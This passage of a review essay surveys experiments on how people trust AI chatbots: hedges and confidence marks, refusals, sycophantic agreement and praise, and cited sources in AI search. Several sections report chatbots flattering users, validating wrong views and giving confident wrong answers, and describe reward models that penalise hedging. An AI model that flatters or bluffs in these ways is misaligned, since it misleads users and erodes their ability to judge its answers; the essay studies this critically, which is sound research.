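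The study is also often cited for the idea that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's unclear", but the evidence for this is weaker. Although first-person hedges lowered agreement significantly and impersonal ones did not, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other. Within the groups, impersonal hedges had the larger effect, lowering agreement with the answers that contained them by about 14 points, compared with about 6 for first-person hedges. The two wordings differed clearly only in their effect on intention to use the system, which was lower with first-person hedges.

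### What a plain answer conveys

Experiments usually use a plain answer as the control condition, but it is not neutral, because people take it as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a trivia game about obscure capital cities in which players could get help from an AI agent called Marvin. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply and chose between relying on it and looking the answer up later. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90 per cent of the time, and looked the answer up about 90 per cent of the time after openings such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" as often as on openings that expressed certainty.

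In a second version, players saw Marvin's whole answer, learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well, and won or lost points. When Marvin was always confident about right answers and always hedged wrong ones, players made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. When he was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, they scored 76 per cent in those rounds and only 86 per cent later, although his wording was by then perfectly reliable. Players who instead saw him hedge five right answers recovered to 98 per cent. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth, so the scores overstate how well ordinary users would do. Other experiments test the same idea at greater length by having people bet on an AI's answers over many rounds.

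*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), by most of the same researchers, then used the game to vary the setting in which the hedge appeared. In each experiment, 50 people each played with two or more agents and again saw only the start of each reply.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| A greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" | Perceived warmth rose by 33 per cent, perceived competence by 8 per cent and reliance by 1.7 per cent |
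| How sure the agent's other replies sounded | People relied on moderately confident replies 52 per cent of the time when the agent usually sounded certain, and 57 per cent when it usually sounded unsure |
| The subject of the question | People relied on moderately confident replies 58 to 60 per cent of the time in mathematics and algebra, and 50 to 53 per cent in law, religion and philosophy |

The paper's summary reports 30 per cent more reliance on agents that people see as more competent. That figure compares users who formed different views of the agent, so it does not measure the effect of the greeting. People who thought an agent competent may have been more willing to rely on it anyway. The greeting itself had very little effect on reliance.

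The finding about earlier confidence matters most for the study of hedges. "I'm pretty sure it's" seems to have less effect when an agent's other replies are more certain, and more effect when they are less certain. If so, no hedge has a fixed effect that a single experiment could measure. The gap is small, though, and the statistics overstate the evidence for it. The reported test has 1,998 degrees of freedom, which matches 1,000 computer-generated resamples for each agent. Resampling reuses the answers of the same 50 people and adds no new evidence, so the very small p-value is weak evidence that the gap is real. Other researchers have since rerun the game with language models in place of people.

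### Length as a sign of confidence

People also read features of an answer other than hedges as signs of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct, judging from the accompanying explanation. The questions were multiple-choice items from academic subjects or short trivia questions, and the models got 50 to 63 per cent right.

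They compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, and defined two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. With the model's default explanations, people overestimated its accuracy.

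In a second experiment, the model wrote explanations in every combination of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but could not have made the answers more accurate, because the model chose each answer before writing the explanation. Longer explanations also contain more reasoning and detail, so the experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the length itself or to the added content.

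Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's confidence, using a doubtful explanation where the model's probability was low and a firm one where it was high. Both gaps narrowed. People were less credulous overall and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' random hedges could not have made people better at telling them apart by themselves, since they contained no information about the answers.

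### Hedges in the right and the wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested the effect of placement by comparing well-placed and badly placed hedges with identical wording. In a puzzle task, a person who could see the target pattern told an AI, GPT-4.1, which piece to place and where. The AI could see the 24 available pieces but not the pattern, so an instruction like "the pink spiral piece" might fit two of them. The researchers showed recordings of such sessions to 210 people, who judged them from the instructor's point of view. For each piece the AI placed, participants rated how likely the move was to be correct and how confident the AI sounded, and said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

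There were five groups of 41 to 43 people. The first saw the AI's original messages, which tended to be vague. The second saw messages with a precise description of the chosen piece added. The third and fourth also saw these descriptions, but with hedges on some placements. For the third group, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. For the fourth, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge whenever its probabilities were spread widely enough. The fifth group saw the original messages and the AI's board.

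| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Precise descriptions | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Descriptions, hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Descriptions, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

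With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. A description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding accurate hedges to the description cut acceptance of the hedged placements from 59 to 34 per cent, and people could then tell right placements from wrong ones as well as those who could see the board.

The hedges based on the model's uncertainty made the AI sound about as unsure as the accurate hedges did. Participants rated its confidence at 57 out of 100, against 59 with the accurate hedges and 86 with descriptions alone, so both versions would have passed a manipulation check. But only 29 of the 42 placements with the uncertainty-based hedges were wrong, a precision of 69 per cent. Acceptance of the 13 correct placements fell from 87 to 49 per cent, while acceptance of the 29 wrong ones fell from 57 to 41 per cent, a smaller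 drop that was not significant. Acceptance of the wrong placements without a hedge rose from 56 to 62 per cent, possibly because people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

A precision of 69 per cent is only slightly better than the roughly 64 per cent that random hedging would have reached, since the AI was wrong on about 64 per cent of the placements in this study. The model's uncertainty was no better than chance at ranking the right and wrong placements here. The experiment therefore compares perfect placement of hedges with nearly random placement, and provides little evidence about anything in between. The fall from 87 to 49 per cent is also based on only 13 placements, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Over all correct placements, the fall was 18 points, which was not significant (p = 0.09).

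This result looks like the opposite of Kim and colleagues', whose random hedges made people more accurate. The difference is probably that people with a medical question could search the web for a better answer, while people judging the puzzle had only the AI's message. The puzzle participants could say they would ask the AI to check, but the study counted that as not accepting the placement. In a live session, asking about a correct placement would take a few seconds and then end in acceptance. A badly placed hedge therefore probably does the most harm where checking is impossible or difficult.

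### Whether models hedge when they are wrong

A chatbot has no answer key, so whether hedges help in practice depends on how well models' own expressions of doubt track their errors.

To test this, researchers need to know how confident a sentence sounds to a reader. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes one way to build a confidence scale. A language model wrote 50 sentences giving the same answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusal, and people then annotated them.

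Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA and Claude, and found that only about 5 per cent of the replies contained any wording of certainty or doubt. When prompted to express their confidence, most of the models used confident wording more often than hedges. Answers with confident wording were right 53 per cent of the time and answers with hedges 32 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Hedging was therefore a useful warning, but a reader who trusted every confident answer would have been misled almost half the time.

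The puzzle study, which is more recent, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each model used general hedges in fewer than 1 per cent of turns. The models sometimes asked a clarifying question instead, GPT-5 on 17 per cent of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6 per cent and GPT-4.1 on 3.5 per cent. GPT-5 asked in roughly the right places, on 22 per cent of instructions where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece and 11 per cent where it had chosen correctly. The other two models asked too rarely to show a pattern.

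When the researchers asked the models directly how sure they were, the models reported more uncertainty than they had expressed in their answers. This reported uncertainty predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66, where 0.50 is guessing. Adding a hedge whenever uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57 to 68 per cent of the errors, but also 41 to 48 per cent of the correct placements.

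The weakness came from pieces that looked alike. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, both errors and reported uncertainty rose, as they should. When they kept the instructions clear but filled the board with lookalike pieces, errors rose from 19 to 50 per cent and reported uncertainty barely changed. Instead of dividing its belief among the lookalikes, the model often moved nearly all of it to one of them, and was then almost as confident in the wrong piece as it would have been in the right one. A model that hedged in line with its confidence would therefore give these wrong answers without a hedge.

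Steyvers and colleagues found model confidence more useful, since matching the wording to it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used factual questions, where a model's probabilities may be more informative than in a visual puzzle, and chose them so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high. In everyday use a model is likely to be highly confident most of the time, so hedges have less variation to convey. How far users can trust a chatbot's hedges thus depends on the task, and they have no easy way of knowing which kind of task they are doing.

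### Percentages, labels and sentences

A chatbot could also show its confidence beside the answer, as a figure or a label. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats by showing each of 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The conversation was about the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had nothing added. Others had a label reading high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". As in Kim and colleagues' study, the level of confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

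Participants rated an answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average when it had a high-confidence mark and 3.62 when it had a low-confidence mark. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The marks were arbitrary, but they affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. The gap between high and low confidence was about the same whether the mark was a percentage, label, bubble or sentence.

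Average trust differed slightly between formats, with plain labels scoring about an eighth of a standard deviation above percentages. But each format's average combines people who saw a high confidence mark with people who saw a low one. A format that worked perfectly would raise trust in the first group and lower it in the second, so its average might look no different from showing no mark. Average trust shows which format people like, but it is a poor test of which one helps them.

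Once the researchers told participants whether the answer had been correct, the differences in trust between formats disappeared, and trust depended on correctness instead. It rose by about 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Trust also dropped more after a high-confidence mark than after a low one, and Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But the extra drop averaged only about 0.15 points, and part of it may reflect the slightly higher trust that answers with high marks had before participants learned whether they were correct.

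Eight interviews before the experiment suggest one reason why percentages did no better than words. Some interviewees took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85 per cent chance of being right, others that 85 per cent of the answer was accurate, and others that it was an 85 per cent match to its source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, which would give a user a reason not to check it.

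### Refusals, and what candour costs

A refusal goes further than a hedge because it gives the user no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. One group received nine correct answers and nine false ones. The other groups received two or four refusals, and the remaining replies were again half correct and half false. Some refusals gave a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, and others gave none.

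People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

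Yet overall ratings of the assistant, which combined warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, did not differ significantly between groups. With about 120 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly a third of a point or more between any two groups, so it may have missed a small drop in ratings. People with a strong need for definite answers did prefer the assistant that never refused, by 0.41 points.

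Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusing some questions makes an AI's other answers more credible, as it might if people took refusal for a sign of high standards. It did not. Participants were right not to trust the other answers more, because the researchers had spread the refusals evenly over the questions and half of the remaining answers were still false. The experiment can't show whether people would notice if an AI refused only when it would otherwise have been wrong.

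The common claim that an AI loses users' trust by being candid about its doubts is true of single answers, and that loss is often desirable. In both of Kim and colleagues' hedged groups, people had less confidence in the answers that carried a hedge, and in the puzzle study the same reaction protected people from errors. Whether people also lose trust in the assistant itself seems to depend on how much doubt it expresses.

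| Study | Doubt expressed | Effect on views of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Refused 2 or 4 questions in 18 | No clear change in overall rating |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal hedge on half of the answers | No clear change |
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedge on half of the answers | Trust beliefs unchanged, intention to use down from 3.25 to 2.91 |
| Zhou and colleagues, *REL-A.I.* | Hedged a third of replies and never sounded certain | Competence 2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for an agent that never sounded unsure |

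In the last of these, 40 per cent of players were willing to work with the unsure agent again, compared with 74 per cent for the confident one. The four comparisons differ in much besides the amount of doubt, so the pattern is only suggestive. The *REL-A.I.* players also saw only the opening words of each reply, so they had little but the agent's confidence to judge it by. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning that an answer was wrong reduced trust far more than any mark of low confidence did. If people usually found out about errors, they could well trust an AI that hedged its doubtful answers more than one that stated them confidently.

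People often don't find out that a chatbot has bluffed, and developers collect their ratings while the bluff still looks like an answer. Zhou and colleagues examined public datasets in which people compared pairs of texts, the kind developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.0 per cent of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5 per cent of those they chose. That difference is slight, but a reward model, a program trained on such choices to score a chatbot's replies, magnified it. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The GPT and LLaMA models they compared used more hedges than expressions of certainty before this stage of training and fewer afterwards.

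## Experiments with single conversations: agreement, praise and validation

Researchers can script a hedge because it is a few words that they add to an answer or leave out. Flattery is harder to script because it depends on what the user says, so most experiments on agreement and praise let people talk to a live model. Researchers use a hidden system prompt to make the model agree, praise or challenge. After a few minutes of conversation, participants rate the model and answer questions about what they discussed.

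Researchers can't control a conversation once it starts, and every participant reads different words. The model and the user respond to each other, so a small difference in the model's instructions can grow over several turns. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot more humanlike, both the chatbot and its users wrote more, although nobody had told the model to, so changing its manner also changed the length of the conversation.

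The model may also fail to follow its instruction. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, tested a chatbot built to agree with everything, and excluded participants if it gave them accurate answers or if they had not followed the instructions, which removed 70 people and left 100. Only the group with the agreeing chatbot could lose people because of the chatbot's accurate answers. If the chatbot gave these more often to users who argued, the remaining users were more compliant than the comparison group, and random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable. Keeping everyone avoids that problem but makes the estimated effect smaller, because some people in the "flattery" group never received any flattery.

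### Advice about a personal conflict

The version of Cheng and colleagues' work published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third experiment to the two described earlier, bringing the total to 2,405 participants in the United States.

Two of the experiments used prewritten replies. The researchers took four disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers judge whether the person posting behaved badly, choosing cases where the readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o's own reply served as the sycophantic version, and the researchers had the model rewrite it in the same style to reach the readers' verdict. Participants read one version in the role of the poster and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. One experiment also varied the tone, so that the reply sounded either like a close friend or neutral and machine-like. The other varied the label, so that some participants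 believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had.

In the live chat, 800 people talked with GPT-4o about their own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table gives the difference in points between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

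| Outcome | Fixed text, tone varied (804 people) | Fixed text, label varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity (0–7) | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
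| Likelihood of returning for similar questions (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. For the live chat, the confidence intervals imply standardised effects of about 0.6 for the belief in being right and about 0.3 for the other measures. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

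In live chat, the chatbot affected people's view of the conflict half as much as in the tone experiment and their willingness to make amends about a third as much, but its effect on trust was only slightly smaller. One likely reason for the smaller effects is that people who imagine being a stranger have no opinion to defend, whereas people who lived through a conflict know far more about it than the chatbot does. The researchers had also picked disputes in which readers had blamed the poster, while the real conflicts were more ambiguous. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the richer setting and how much from the different conflicts.

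In the label test, people who believed that a person had written the reply rated the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher and its ability 0.56 points higher, and they were more willing to return. However, the label made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of the conflict. Participants who considered the adviser objective were swayed more, but the experiment did not randomise that belief, so being persuaded may have led them to call the adviser objective.

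One chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other condemned users whatever they had done. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of any difference in trust came from approval raising it and how much from criticism lowering it. If the critical chatbot did lose trust, some of that loss may have been deserved, since a chatbot that condemns everyone will be wrong about some of them.

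### When agreement seems sincere

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) separately varied two forms of approval, compliments and one-sided arguments, using GPT-4o chatbots that discussed driverless cars with 224 people in conversations of about six minutes. Every conversation began with a balanced overview. After the user gave an opinion, the adaptive chatbot presented only arguments on the user's side, while the consistent one kept presenting both sides. Each type had a complimentary version, told to use phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and a neutral version, told to avoid praise and emotion. All four versions used the same background material.

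The researchers expected that a chatbot that changed its position to suit the user would provoke less reactance, the tendency to resist messages that seem to push, but might also seem insincere. Reactance was lower with the adaptive chatbots whatever their tone, averaging 2.09 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 for the consistent ones. The effect on how sincere the chatbots seemed, measured by ratings of authenticity, depended on the tone.

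| Perceived authenticity (1–7) | Gave both sides | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Sun and Wang's explanation is that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought but suspect a motive when several appear together. Twenty-six participants who used the complimentary, adaptive chatbot called it overly agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man". Agreement in a neutral tone was easier to mistake for a considered judgement. One participant noticed that the chatbot was agreeing but credited their own arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

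Sun and Wang conclude that adapting to the user changed how authentic the chatbot seemed, which raised trust when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the tone was complimentary. An ordinary experimental comparison supports the link from adaptation to authenticity. The link from authenticity to trust rests on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much adaptation changes authenticity and how closely trust follows authenticity, then multiplies the two. The experiment did not randomise authenticity, so some participants may have called the chatbot sincere because they already trusted it. The authenticity scale also asked whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please its users, which is close to asking whether it was sycophantic.

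The estimated effect on trust is small. The two tones differ by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale of how reliable and expert the chatbot seemed. With compliments, adaptation lowered authenticity by 0.48 points, which implies a loss of about 0.09 points in trust. Without them, it raised authenticity by 0.38 points, which implies a gain of about 0.07. Sun and Wang also estimate that adaptation raised trust by 0.25 points on the same scale by reducing reactance. The two estimates come from separate analyses and may overlap, but they suggest that a chatbot that both praised and agreed could still have gained trust overall.

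Participants may also not have noticed the compliments. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 on qualities such as encouragement and warmth, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant (p = 0.012), but with their reported standard errors of 0.11 for each average, a gap of 0.16 could easily arise by chance. The interaction depends on this small difference. Sun and Wang had also planned their sample to detect an interaction nearly twice as large as the one they found, so the result needs repeating in a larger study.

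Cheng and colleagues' test of tone provides some independent support. Their statistical model implies that a sycophantic reply in a neutral tone raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points, while the same reply in the tone of a close friend barely raised it. The confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Tone did not significantly change how far the reply shifted people's views of the conflict, so more obvious flattery may somewhat reduce trust in the chatbot without making its advice less persuasive.

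### Warmth with nothing to agree with

If compliments and one-sided arguments have separate effects, a warm manner might raise trust even when the user expresses no opinion to flatter. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this in everyday small talk between a chatbot and 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The study was part of a project covering ten countries and 3,500 people. The researchers varied how human the chatbot looked and wrote, for example by giving it a name, informal wording and uneven response times. Separately, they varied how sociable it was, telling the sociable version to show empathy, ask friendly follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style.

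With both changes together, people rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, and their messages showed more engagement (d = 0.25). But in the Trust Game they entrusted it with no more points than the plainest version (d = 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect as small as d = 0.20, conventionally considered small. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence also stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a humanlike manner raises trust only if it also makes people think the chatbot can help them.

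Results differed between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the more humanlike chatbots, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the chatbot that looked and wrote like a person but was not sociable. The analysis was exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. It compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 estimates, and about five of them would look significant by chance alone. These differences are a reason for caution in applying American results elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about Brazil or Japan in particular.

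### When the ordinary chatbot already flatters

Commercial chatbots flatter users a good deal. Researchers who use an ordinary chatbot as the control for a flattering one often overlook this and assume that the control contains no flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. When Reddit readers had blamed the poster, the models still took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

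Before showing anyone the default version of GPT-5.4-mini, which had no added instruction, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* measured how far it was from neutral. The study ran standard tests on the default, an objective version and two agreeable versions, all built on the same model.

| Share of cases in which the model... | Objective | Default | Gently agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
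| Validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepted the user's framing without question | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Cleared both sides when each told the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Gave the right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

All four versions scored 53 or 54 per cent on a general knowledge test without user pressure, so the instructions changed how the model treated people without changing its general knowledge. The default version was closer to the agreeable versions in validating users and accepting their framing, but much closer to the objective version in judging both sides of a conflict. An experiment that uses the default as its control therefore starts with a high level of validation and a lower level of giving in to users.

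Two hundred people then discussed a four-day week, a ban on single-use plastics and social media moderation with one of the four versions. After each conversation, they rated how much they had trusted the chatbot's information and reasoning on a five-point scale. The default averaged 4.26 and the objective version 3.73. Adjusted for the topic and the participants' starting opinions, the gap was 0.52 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). People also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two agreeable versions did not differ significantly from the default on any of these ratings.

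With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a point between the default and the flattering versions. The results do show that the loss of trust from removing the default's flattery was larger than any gain from adding more. But the objective instruction also told the model to be brief, point out flaws the user had not asked about, and say "I am not certain, but..." when it was unsure. The instructions for the agreeable versions told the model to avoid expressing doubt. Some of the lost trust may therefore come from hedging or bluntness, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of how the model expressed disagreement.

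A second experiment, in which 198 people received feedback on two emails they had written, measured results instead of ratings. People revised their drafts more with the objective version, adding about 15 words on average, compared with 7 with the gently agreeable one. The final emails, graded by a language model, did not differ significantly in quality between the four groups. They were short complaints about a wrong delivery and noisy neighbours, and most participants rated their own English as advanced, so better feedback had little room to improve the emails.

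*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how chatbots affect people's decisions. Each of 1,500 participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some after talking to a default chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The group without a chatbot was needed to measure the effect of the default chatbot.

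The default chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who had no chat. A one-sided chatbot still mentions some considerations that the user had missed, and apparently these outweighed the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

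Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version, which favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points, had a weaker moderating effect than the default, so sycophancy influenced decisions. But even that version did not push people further apart than having no chat did.

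People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the default version in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average. They suggest that today's chatbots may already provide about as much validation as users want. That would make sense if developers train models on users' immediate ratings, because training would add flattery until it stopped raising the ratings.

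Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on four divisive political issues. Standard chatbots did not change people's attitudes, but chatbots explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or to oppose the user sometimes did.

### Questions that have a right answer

A user who likes an approving reply about whether an apology is due may never find a reason to doubt it, because they can't look up the answer as they could for a factual question. In Carro's experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they guessed, could consult a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to use the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it afterwards.

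Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeing version. Self-reported trust rose after using the standard chatbot and fell after using the agreeing one, both by less than a point on a five-point scale. An agreeing chatbot is useless for this task because it is right only when the user already is, and people noticed this. The experiment compared exaggerated agreement with a normal assistant, so it can't show how people would respond to subtler flattery.

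Carro told half of the participants the correct answer after each question, to test whether people object to being misled or to the flattery itself. The drop in trust was significant among those who learned the answers (p = 0.002) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). Carro nevertheless concludes that people distrusted the flattery either way, because in open comments most of those who never learned the answers still called the chatbot unreliable. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment is too small to settle the question. Sixteen people in the group without the answers followed the chatbot on all three questions, having no better source, though 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

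People don't always notice when a chatbot confirms their mistakes, and novices in a technical subject may lack the knowledge to do so. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2026) in which a sycophantic assistant hindered people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. The outcome probably depends on whether the user discovers the error, so having a right answer helps only if someone reveals it.

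*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a planned trial that tests this directly. In it, 800 people will each rate AI answers to 30 multiple-choice questions. When a participant is wrong, the AI will agree 45 per cent of the time in one group and 25 per cent in the other, but will give the correct answer at nearly the same rate in both (44 and 47 per cent). This separates agreement from accuracy, which Carro's design could not do. Some participants will learn the correct answer before they rate the AI and others only afterwards, so the researchers can measure how much agreement still appeals to people who know they were wrong. The registry entry, last updated in May 2026, lists the trial as in development and contains no results.

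### Why the results disagree

| Study | Subject | More flattering version | Compared with | Effect on the more flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Approving, about as much as commercial chatbots | Told to disapprove | Trusted more |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy opinions | Default | Told to be objective | Trusted more |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy opinions | Told to be agreeable | Default | No clear difference |
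| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | Told to be more sycophantic | Default | Less useful and enjoyable |
| Carro | Factual questions | Told to agree always | Default | Trusted and followed less |

Differences in baseline explain most of the contradiction between findings that sycophancy increases trust and findings that it reduces trust. Flattery raises trust when the comparison is between an unusually critical chatbot and one about as flattering as the default, but it has no effect on trust or reduces it when the comparison is between the default and a more flattering chatbot. These results would fit a curve in which trust rises with flattery, levels off around the default and then falls.

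The evidence for the falling part of the curve is weaker, because the clearest drop comes from Carro's small study, where the flattery was extreme and the questions had right answers. Subject and baseline change together here, so either could explain the drop. Only an experiment that tests several levels of flattery on both factual and personal questions could show which, and it would need many more than 50 people per version.

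The effect of disagreement also depends on what is measured. Disagreement strongly affects ratings of respect and enjoyment, partly because being contradicted is unpleasant whether or not the contradiction is right. Its effect on behaviour is less predictable. In the policy discussions, the objective chatbot scored half a point lower on trust than the default, but people changed their opinion in 36 per cent of conversations with it and 38 per cent of those with the default. Their confidence differed more, falling in 14 per cent of conversations with the objective version and under 4 per cent of those with the default. If a chatbot is meant to help people notice when they might be wrong, some of the discomfort that lowers its rating may be a sign that it is working.

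## Experiments that add sources, search tools and warnings

In most of the experiments so far, people had little besides the answer itself to judge it by. Other experiments added links, coloured highlights, scores from other users, warnings or a search engine, so they better show whether an answer's wording still matters when people have other information.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to how much of its effect a cue loses when it competes with others. Researchers would have to test the cue both alone and among other cues, then compare the raw effects, and hardly any have done so. Most of these experiments show only whether a cue still has an effect on a busier screen, how that effect compares with those of other cues, and whether it changes people's behaviour or only their ratings.

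### Sources, right and wrong

The largest experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), recruited 4,927 Americans in March and April 2024 and showed them answers on an imitation search page. Google's AI had written the answers to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score after reversing the one for bias. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

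One group saw only the AI's answer. Four others saw the same text with one addition, and a sixth saw the text laid out as an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written it.

| Compared with the AI's answer alone | Trust (points) | Willingness to share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured marks of uncertainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
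| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Same text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

These effects are small. References raised trust by about 0.07 standard deviations, and the marks lowered it by about 0.13. The main analysis also treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. To largely avoid this problem, Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and checked how often chance produced differences as large. The p-value for the effect of references on trust rose from below 0.001 to 0.03, while the effect of the marks remained clearly significant. The finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.27), although people were still more willing to share the ordinary result.

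For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer in which one reference led to a broken or irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the faulty reference, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that references raise trust even when invalid. But they changed only one link and left the text alone, so the claims in the second version were just as accurate as those in the first.

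Most people probably never opened the faulty link, since the group with references made about one extra click for every three pages and had several links to choose from. The references therefore worked mainly as a sign that someone could check the answer. Google's unaltered answer on how governments fight inflation shows the danger better than the broken links do. It included measures against deflation and cited an article about fighting deflation. References raised trust in that answer too, although the article's title might have been enough to reveal the mistake.

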